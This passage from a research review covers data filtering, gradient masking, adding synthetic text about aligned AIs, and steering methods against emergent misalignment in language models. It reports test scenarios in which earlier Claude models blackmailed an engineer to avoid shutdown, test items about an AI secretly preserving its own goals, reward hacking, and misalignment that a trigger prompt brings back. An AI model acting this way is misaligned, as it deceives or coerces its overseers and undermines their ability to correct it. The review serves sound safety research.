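The classifier can be trained on imprecise labels. When the researchers gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting classifiers filtered only slightly worse. A larger token classifier trained on a small one's labels also outperformed the small one, but the same was not true of document classifiers. A possible reason is that mistakes on single tokens partly cancel out, because the same word appears in many contexts with different labels. Random flips also partly cancel out,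 so they may do less harm than the errors of a real classifier that misses every mention of some drug.

### Storing flagged text in a removable part

Like Anthropic's GRAM, gradient routing confines what a model learns from flagged text to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Training uses the gradient to determine how each parameter should change to lower the loss on the current text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block this gradient at chosen points so that certain text changes only certain parameters.

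In one of their experiments, they built a steering direction into a 303-million-parameter model during training by routing the word "California" to a single number in each activation. Adding to that number afterwards made the model write about California. The words most closely associated with the number included "Sacramento", as intended, but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Choosing the direction in advance did not prevent it from overlapping with neighbouring concepts.

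The researchers also routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "cell", to a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model, and then deleted that part. The deletion raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 on papers related to biological threats. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the threat-related papers, but its loss on such papers was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 on web text.

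Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method into selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles that a classifier labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. For a tenth of the remaining text, they switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. The other nine tenths trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

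The method is meant to handle unwanted text that a classifier misses. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update it too, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the missed text.

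The table gives each method's compute penalty in the Wikipedia experiment, which is the share of compute that an unfiltered model could save and still match that method's loss. In Rathi and Radford's terms, a 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown and a 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
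| Remove articles on neighbouring sciences too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general subjects because they used the saved compute to train on more articles about them. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved far more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter did, but removing just the biology articles preserved much more still. Compared with removing those articles, masking raises the penalty in neighbouring sciences from 7% to 38%, and whether the extra forgetting is worth that depends on how dangerous the remaining biology knowledge is.

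Gradient masking helps less with false positives. If the classifier mistakes a chemistry article for biology, training on the article updates only the reserved part, and deleting that part deletes most of what the model learned from the article. When Shilov and colleagues simulated both kinds of error in the two-language experiment, masking removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever the classifier missed some Spanish text, but it usually left the model worse at English.

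In principle, a developer could also keep the model from before the deletion and offer it to trusted biologists. In the main Wikipedia experiment, however, that version had an 85% penalty on biology because so few parameters had been free to learn the subject. Looser masking cut this penalty to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%. Rathi and Radford suggest adding the removed text back late in training instead. Filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training, so filtering early in training appears to matter most.

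*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their specialised subnetworks. The method moves hazardous knowledge into removable subnetworks and trains the others to work without them.

### Training against flagged text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents as negative examples. They first remove the documents with the highest scores for medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step on the most medical of these documents, which make up 5% of the corpus. This step, called gradient ascent, changes the parameters θ to raise the loss instead of lowering it:

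θ ← θ + cη∇L,

where η is the usual step size and c sets the strength.

The table compares models with about one billion parameters. The first three columns show the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model. The subject columns measure how badly a model predicts the correct answers to exam questions. The last column shows how much PubMed text an attacker needs to bring the model's medical loss down to the unfiltered model's level.

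| Method | General web text | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took 20 times as much training with DETER as with document filtering alone, and DETER harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, so the obstacle is small. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

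This comparison favours token filtering less than the threshold sweep does. Token filtering hurt medicine more than document filtering did, but it also hurt biology more, and with each filter the loss on biology questions rose about a third as much as the loss on medical questions. Because the comparison uses only one setting of each filter, it doesn't show how much document filtering would have hurt biology at the same medical loss, so the sweep is still the better test of that.

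A false positive can do more harm under DETER than under any filter. If a harmless biology paper looks medical, a filter deletes it and the model learns nothing from it. If the paper scores high enough to enter the top 5%, DETER also trains the model to predict such text badly. Glarou and Jaggi recognise this risk but did not vary the classifier's quality to measure it. In smaller models they tried ascent on the medical tokens alone. This could reduce the spillover into biology, but it also made medicine easier to relearn.

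The method can go badly wrong if ordinary and ascent steps share the running averages of past gradients that training algorithms use to smooth updates. In a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on biology papers rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.6 with shared ones. The loss on general web text was almost the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the severe damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

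### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is easier to filter accurately than a rare subject because it is common. If a fifth of all tokens are medical, a token classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 82%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, a classifier for weapons has a precision below 2% if only one token in 1,000 concerns them. None of these experiments shows that a token classifier can achieve the much lower false-positive rate that a rare subject needs.

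Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, but a paper on making a virus more transmissible shares most of its technical words with a paper on a vaccine against it, and the danger may lie in how a few ordinary-looking steps fit together. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas a developer would ideally remove the text that makes a model capable. Some of that text may contain no obvious medical knowledge. For harder subjects, an autoencoder trained on a small model may also lack the features needed to label tokens, although this is less serious because coarser labels have also worked.

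Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and call for tests beyond seven billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues stopped at 254 million parameters and measured only loss, so they could not test for dangerous capabilities.

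Like the models in *Deep Ignorance*, these models had too little specialist knowledge of biology to show how much less useful filtering would make a model to experts. The researchers again counted lost knowledge of virology as success. A developer protecting a frontier model would have to separate the dangerous part of virology from the rest, which is a finer distinction than the one between medicine and biology.

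## Removing text about AI from pretraining

People have written a great deal about artificial intelligence that lies to its makers or resists being switched off. A language model learns to predict such text, and its developer then asks it to respond as an AI assistant, so it may behave the way it has learned AIs behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers or users, for example by deceiving them or seizing resources.

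To test the idea, researchers trained language models from scratch on web text with and without discussion of AI. They also trained models on extra documents, written by other language models, in which AIs behave well or badly.

### A filter for AI discourse

The filter has two rules. The first removes any document that contains at least one of 221 terms, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, AI companies, AI safety organisations and technical terms such as "LLM". The list also includes "transformer", which can mean the standard design for language models or a piece of electrical equipment. The second rule removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 suspicious words. Some of these, such as "kills" and "manipulates", are clearly negative, but others, such as "goals" and "consciousness", are not. The two words can be anywhere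 in the document, so a page about a school's robot competition would match if it mentioned the team's goals.

Tice and colleagues chose recall over precision to be confident that little text about AI remained. They wrote the list by hand, aiming to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, the later stage that *Deep Ignorance* called annealing. Recall may be lower on new documents, since the researchers designed the list around those 230.

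The paper does not report the filter's precision, which would be hard to define because the filter is meant to remove neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. Removing an accurate article about neural networks therefore counts as correct, though few developers would call the article harmful. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers, so the filter probably removed a lot of ordinary computer science text.

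Tice and colleagues print passages from three of the documents they removed. One is a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethical use of AI by the US Department of Defense. Another is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course before a guest says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The third praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, then introduces six types of AI that developers should avoid. None of these passages describes an AI turning against its developers. The researchers say their filtering rules are probably unsuitable for a production model.

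### The training and the test

The models followed the setup of *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format. For the filtered model, the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

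Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test, which has 4,174 questions. It based 2,671 of them on articles and podcasts about AI risk, and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight prompt formats.

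For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents included research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction. The researchers added one set or the other to the training data, where it made up about 1% of the total. They had no documents written for the textbook questions, so they could test whether any effect carried over to those questions.

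The last two columns of the table show results after post-training, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and then trained them with DPO. The benchmark average covers seven tests of general ability.

| Training data | Misaligned, article questions | Misaligned, textbook questions | Misaligned, article questions, after post-training | Benchmark average, after post-training |
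|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 49% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 48% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 46% |
| Unfiltered, aligned AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 45% |
| Filtered, aligned AIs added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 47% |

On the article questions, filtering alone lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about aligned AIs to the unfiltered data lowered it to 9%. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but most of the extra gain disappeared after post-training. When the prompt did not tell the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the model trained with both was slightly worse than the one trained with added documents alone (15.6% against 13.2%). Tice and colleagues conclude that the small benefit of filtering does not justify the work and the risk of losing useful text.

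The documents about misaligned AIs had a much weaker effect. They raised the rate by six points on the article questions and made almost no difference on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model that had read them was less misaligned than both the unfiltered and filtered models. This seems to conflict with the idea that bad examples simply make a model worse. Perhaps early exposure made post-training more effective, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. But when the researchers added the bad examples only in midtraining, the post-trained model had a rate of 47%, higher than the unfiltered model's. The researchers have no clear explanation.

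### Why adding text can work better

Suppose a corpus contains 100 portrayals of treacherous AIs and 20 of trustworthy ones. A filter that removes 95% of both leaves five and one, so treacherous portrayals still outnumber trustworthy ones five to one. Adding 1,000 trustworthy portrayals to the original corpus instead would make them outnumber treacherous ones by about ten to one. A model's behaviour does not follow directly from such counts, but the example shows why filtering out all AI discourse may leave a model without a clear pattern for how an AI should behave.

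A personality test gives some support for this. The filtered model gave answers closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model did, and scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. So filtering did not improve every measure of character, although it did improve the score on the main test.

The added documents also contain information that no filter can supply. In many of them, an AI considers a harmful action and explains why it chooses another. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in such situations. Maini and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since training on only the safest text made their model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

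How well added text works depends heavily on its content. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These stories worked far less well than the documents written around the test scenarios. The researchers suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that a model of this size cannot generalize from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions.

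Anthropic had more success with fiction in larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional scenario in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic blaming this behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. Kutasov and colleagues add that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar settings the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

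One experiment cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. In a smaller experiment, stories unrelated to blackmail or similar tests also reduced misalignment, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But these experiments did not remove the stories about evil AIs, so they cannot show how much of the blackmail those stories caused.

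### What adding text costs

Tice and colleagues spent an estimated $4,000 to $8,000 generating 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, enough for both the aligned and misaligned sets. Training one model cost about $35,000. A developer can also add the text late, whereas filtering requires training a new model from the beginning. The researchers trained a finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them about aligned AIs. After post-training, its misalignment rate was 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for the model that had received 11 times as much synthetic text throughout training.

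Adding text lowered scores on general benchmarks more than filtering did. The average fell by four points when the researchers added text throughout training, about two when they added it late, and one when they filtered. Adding text throughout training lowered scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 85% to 74%, and on PIQA from 66% to 55%. Adding it late had little effect on ARC-Easy but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each version only once.

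The most obvious loss from filtering is knowledge about AI itself, which the benchmarks would hardly measure. In an online discussion of a draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers expects filtered models to understand AI much less well, which would make them worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers. The researcher does not expect to recommend such filtering. A commenter, Jozdien, raises another risk. A model that has never read about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on a task) may try it less often, but if it does discover it during training, it may learn worse lessons from the experience because it lacks the context to understand it.

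Adding text could also distort a model's knowledge. Millions of documents in which AIs make the right choice might make the model too trusting of other AI systems, or too optimistic when someone asks about the risks of AI. Tice and colleagues did not test for this.

### Does the test measure misalignment?

With two options, random guessing gives a misalignment rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is not far from having no preference. Small models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, and this tendency was strongest in the unfiltered model. Averaging over both orders cancels the preference for one position but pulls the score towards 50%. If a model answers a share s of questions by position and picks the misaligned action on a share m of the rest, its score is

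0.5s + m(1 − s).

If the unfiltered model had the same underlying rate as the filtered one, 31%, it would have to answer about 72% of questions by position to score 45%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option 40% to 60% of the time, which corresponds to answering at most 20% of questions by position. Position bias therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

The answer key is mostly clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when the researchers told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. But a model can therefore get a good score just by recognising the answer the developer wants. A few of the key's answers are also doubtful. It marks keeping a system prompt confidential when told to as misaligned in one question, and sharing safety information through an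 unauthorised channel as aligned in another.

Models that the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to be misaligned scored much worse on the test, which is better evidence that it measures misalignment. But choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test is very different from acting over many steps with tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

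The synthetic documents are a more serious problem because the researchers built them from the test questions. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model had not simply memorised answers. But those questions cover similar subjects to the test questions in the same format, and one language model wrote both sets.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on scenarios resembling their test lowered its misalignment rate on the test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. They got an equally large improvement on the test from only three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, and that model also did better in a broader assessment. The fall to 9% in *Alignment Pretraining* may therefore overstate how much the added documents would improve behaviour in other situations.

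### Further fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. In the earlier draft, they had reported that similar fine-tuning largely undid the benefits of post-training in two of the models, so the result may depend on details of the data and training.

Harmful fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the four main models, leaving out the one that combined filtering with added text, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned well beyond those subjects. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on text about aligned AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. No version of the pretraining data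 consistently protected models better than the others, so a developer would still need to screen the fine-tuning examples or control what the model learns from them.

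## Steering during fine-tuning instead of removing examples

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model more than the skill its developer wants. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned politically right. The model's answers on unrelated political subjects also moved to the right. Filtering works poorly for this problem because the same posts contain both the advice and the slant.

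Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic case, in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to ordinary questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this effect disappeared. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

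Researchers use writing flawed code as a stand-in for a skill that developers want a model to learn. They count a method as a success if the model learns to write flawed code without becoming broadly misaligned. Every example contributes to both the skill and the misalignment, so a filter that removed all the flawed code would leave no training examples.

### A direction for a character trait

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a direction for a trait such as malice. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. Another language model judges the replies, and the researchers keep only those that follow the instruction. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) computes the trait direction e as the difference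 between the model's mean activations on the evil replies and on the helpful ones.

A developer can use the same direction to score training data before fine-tuning, by running the examples through the model and measuring how far their activations extend along e. Comparing this projection with that of other text shows whether the examples express the trait unusually strongly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues propose using such scores to flag suspicious datasets. But deleting the flagged examples is still filtering, and the model won't learn whatever skill they would have taught.

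### Adding the trait while the model trains

*Persona Vectors* also proposes preventative steering, which keeps the examples. The operator adds αe to the activations during fine-tuning and stops once training ends. A simple example shows why this can work, even though it deliberately pushes the model towards malice.

Suppose fitting the training examples requires a reading of 5 along the trait direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5. If the operator adds 5 during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the reading returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the operator subtracts 3 instead, the weights have to produce 8, and the finished model shows the trait more strongly than it would have without steering.

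In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, and the increase appeared in all three training runs. Steering along random directions of the same size did not raise the share.

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences on the same models and data. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. One defence penalised the model for departing from the original model's predictions. Another mixed in ordinary chat examples, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. A third, inoculation prompting, added an instruction to misbehave to the training examples.

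The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets. A good method has a low percentage on unrelated questions and stays close to the top row on the trained subject.

| Method | Unrelated questions, 7B model | Trained subject, 7B model | Unrelated questions, 32B model | Trained subject, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Penalty for change | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
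| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Random chat examples added | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected chat examples added | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Preventative steering gave the lowest broad misalignment, but it also kept models from learning much of the narrow behavior they were being trained on, to a degree that varied by subject. The smaller model wrote flawed code almost as often with steering (51.3%) as without it (51.6%), but gave bad legal advice in only 3.9% of answers instead of 22.7%. A likely reason is that harmful advice lies close to the "evil" direction and flawed code does not. Steering might also make it harder to train a model to write convincing villains.

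Steering did no such damage when the researchers fine-tuned models on two harmless tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, the model scored 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.8% with preventative steering. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the operators, steering did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, while the penalty for change stopped the model from learning the swapped operators at all.

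Steering did, however, interfere with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, rather than from answers someone else wrote as in supervised fine-tuning, and the added vector probably makes those attempts worse. With inoculation prompting, accuracy still reached 91%.

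Adding selected chat examples gave the best balance on the smaller model. The researchers chose examples that an aligned model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly, using the score

s = (L_mis − L_aligned)/(L_aligned + ε),

where each L is a loss and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. They then discarded replies with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning, because too many refusals made the model's answers less coherent. So this method uses a small blocklist too, but a false positive costs only one of many possible additions, not part of the wanted data.

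Most of these scores come from single training runs. Kaczér and colleagues didn't try filtering out the harmful examples or test their models on a broad exam such as MMLU, so their results don't show whether steering preserves more general knowledge than filtering does.

Operators can also steer a model after fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from other experiments. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the misalignment direction in a 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained on bad medical advice, which cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it at every layer reduced the figure to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found that further fine-tuning on harmless examples repaired a misaligned image-and-text model better than steering did, though neither method removed all the misalignment.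 Based on these figures, prevention appears to work better than later steering, but the models, data and tests differ too much to estimate the size of the advantage.

### Removing directions while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes directions from the model's activations during training instead of adding one. It sets the activations' components along chosen directions to zero at every training step, so the model has to fit the examples without them, and stops doing so when training ends. Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted a fixed amount, which training can offset by making the component along that direction larger. Ablation sets the component to zero whatever its size, so training can't offset it at that layer.

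Candidate directions come from a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Someone then has to interpret the candidates and choose which to remove. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the autoencoder version requires training an autoencoder and doing this work for each new model.

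Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from training on flawed code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Betley and colleagues had measured 4.7% misaligned answers in the Qwen model, so a tenfold reduction would leave about 0.5%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* says the method gives a better tradeoff between misalignment and performance on the intended task, but notes that Casademunt and colleagues tested only these two models.

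Nadaf's similar experiment gave a much worse result on the intended task. He ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on identical replies twice, first with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless, then with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. He ablated the directions found from this difference throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while ablating random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so for a developer who wanted that behaviour, deleting the data would have been simpler.

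The method may also work less well outside emergent misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used it to try to remove the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. The paper ablated five directions at the middle layer, but substantial traces remained in every model.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that ablation removes too much, since the original model may need the same direction for the task. Their method, GRASP, tries to prevent only new reliance on it. They first fine-tune a model as usual and find the strongest pattern in how each weight matrix changed, which two unit vectors u and v describe. They then discard that model and fine-tune the original again, removing the pattern from every gradient g:

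g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

Steering during fine-tuning removed all measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on flawed code and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the political drift from the Reddit data and improved the financial advice.

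GRASP requires no labels, but it assumes that the unwanted trait causes the strongest change in the weights. That is plausible if the task is varied and every example shows the same trait. If the task is simple, the strongest change may come from learning the skill itself, and GRASP would then block the skill instead of the trait. The choice of direction also matters. When Nadaf removed his persona directions from the gradients instead of the activations, misalignment barely changed (26.6% against 26.7%).

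### Choosing examples to delete before training

If only some examples are harmful, a filter could still keep the rest, but it would need high recall. Suppose half of 1,000 examples are harmful and a filter removes 90% of those with no false positives. The remaining 550 examples include 50 harmful ones, or 9%. In Gulati and Raval's experiment, data with 10% harmful examples raised the misalignment score from 1.4 to 39.1 out of 100, and entirely harmful data raised it to 70.7. They report the same 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a different experiment, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake.

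*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a higher threshold, between 25% and 75% bad data depending on the dataset, before misalignment appeared. But a persona feature in the activations became active at 5% bad data, when the model still gave no misaligned answers, so reading activations could give an earlier warning than testing behaviour.

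In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the training data, before fine-tuning, whether a model will develop a failure such as flattery or deception. A language model reads samples of the dataset and rates how consistently they push towards that failure. A simple statistical model combines the rating with how often the failure has appeared after earlier fine-tuning and how prone the target model already is to it. Given one case in which the failure appears and one in which it doesn't, the forecaster ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best general-purpose language model they tried when asked for a forecast directly.

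They then used the forecasts to guide a filter. A classifier reads each example along with the forecast and deletes the example if it shows the predicted failure. This process repeats until the forecast risk is no higher than for harmless data. On 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public set of synthetic conversations, the guided filter deleted 244, while the same type of classifier without forecasts deleted 109. For a third version of the data, they kept a random half.

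The researchers fine-tuned four models on each version and used multiple-choice questions to measure how much misalignment the training added. The guided filter led to the smallest increase on all four, tying with the plain classifier on one. The random half led to the largest increase on three. Halving the data removes twice as many examples as the guided filter did, so the researchers also tried deleting 244 examples at random. The table gives the added misalignment in percentage points for three models on which they ran this control.

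| Model | No filtering | Guided filter | 244 random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Random deletion worked better than careful selection on GPT-4.1 but doubled the misalignment on Qwen3.5-4B, which is hard to explain unless results vary a good deal between training runs. The researchers treat a shift of about half a point on a single failure as too small to matter, and only the improvement on Qwen3.5-4B was clearly larger.

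A test with long conversations was also inconclusive. A judge rated GPT-4.1's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores being more concerning. Fine-tuning raised the average score by 0.13 with the unfiltered data and by 0.09 with data from the guided filter, a difference well within the margin of error. The filter helped more when there was more to remove. When flattering business advice made up a tenth of the data, the filter reduced added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

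Some bad examples are also hard to recognise. In a labelled mixture, the plain classifier found 2% of the examples in which an assistant deliberately did poor work. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and the forecasts raised it to 21%. The comparison does not include preventative steering. It measures misalignment, but not what the models failed to learn because the 244 conversations were deleted.

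### False statements that look harmless

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to update a fact. If the new fact contradicts what the model learned earlier, the update resembles training on a false statement. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowingly Wrong* that training on false statements can cause misalignment even when the text contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems. The share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions was 4% after training on slightly wrong answers and more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones, with little loss of general ability.

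They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent events, using two kinds of dataset. One kind came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The researchers deleted the instructions and stories before fine-tuning, so only questions and answers remained. For 11 of the 12 facts, the story-based dataset caused less misalignment.

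A probe on the activations offers a possible explanation. It measured how strongly the fine-tuned model still distinguished the true statement from the false one. The more the activations favoured the true statement, the more misaligned the model's answers were. The stories did more to replace the old fact with the new one, which is also what a developer wants from a genuine update.

Screening the data did not reveal the difference. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both could detect openly harmful content, since they flagged at least 76% of the examples in the bad medical and financial advice datasets.

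Persona vectors did somewhat better. The researchers measured each dataset along eight trait directions and subtracted the result for a matching dataset that stated the true fact. Both kinds of false data scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The two kinds scored about the same, though, so the vectors detected the falsehood without predicting which dataset would do more damage. In the earlier experiments, both the scores and misalignment rose as the answers became more wrong, so the scores have some use as a warning. But they cover only traits that someone chose in advance.

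A threshold on these scores would therefore tend to remove both datasets or neither, and removing both would lose the update. Rewriting the examples as a coherent account looks more promising, although Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not compare it with preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

### An instruction that accounts for the behaviour

Inoculation prompting also keeps every example. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and left it out when they tested the model. The instruction already makes bad answers likely, so fine-tuning does less to change how the model behaves without it. Preventative steering works on the same principle but uses a vector instead of a sentence. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper from the same month also titled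 *Inoculation Prompting*, stress that the method is practical because a developer only has to edit prompts. A business that fine-tunes a model through an API can therefore use the method without access to the activations.

Results vary by model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a fall in misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% on GPT-4.1-mini. Drake and Eberstadt found that the rate fell from 4.75% to zero on a model trained on flawed code, and that the code it wrote became more coherent. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation worked much better on the larger of two models, but preventative steering reduced broad misalignment further on both.

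However, the bad behaviour may remain tied to the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes evidence that restoring or paraphrasing the instruction brings the broad misalignment back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model with the instruction restored could behave worse than one trained without it. Ordinary safety tests leave the instruction out, so they can miss the problem, while a user might trigger it with a prompt that merely resembles the training examples.

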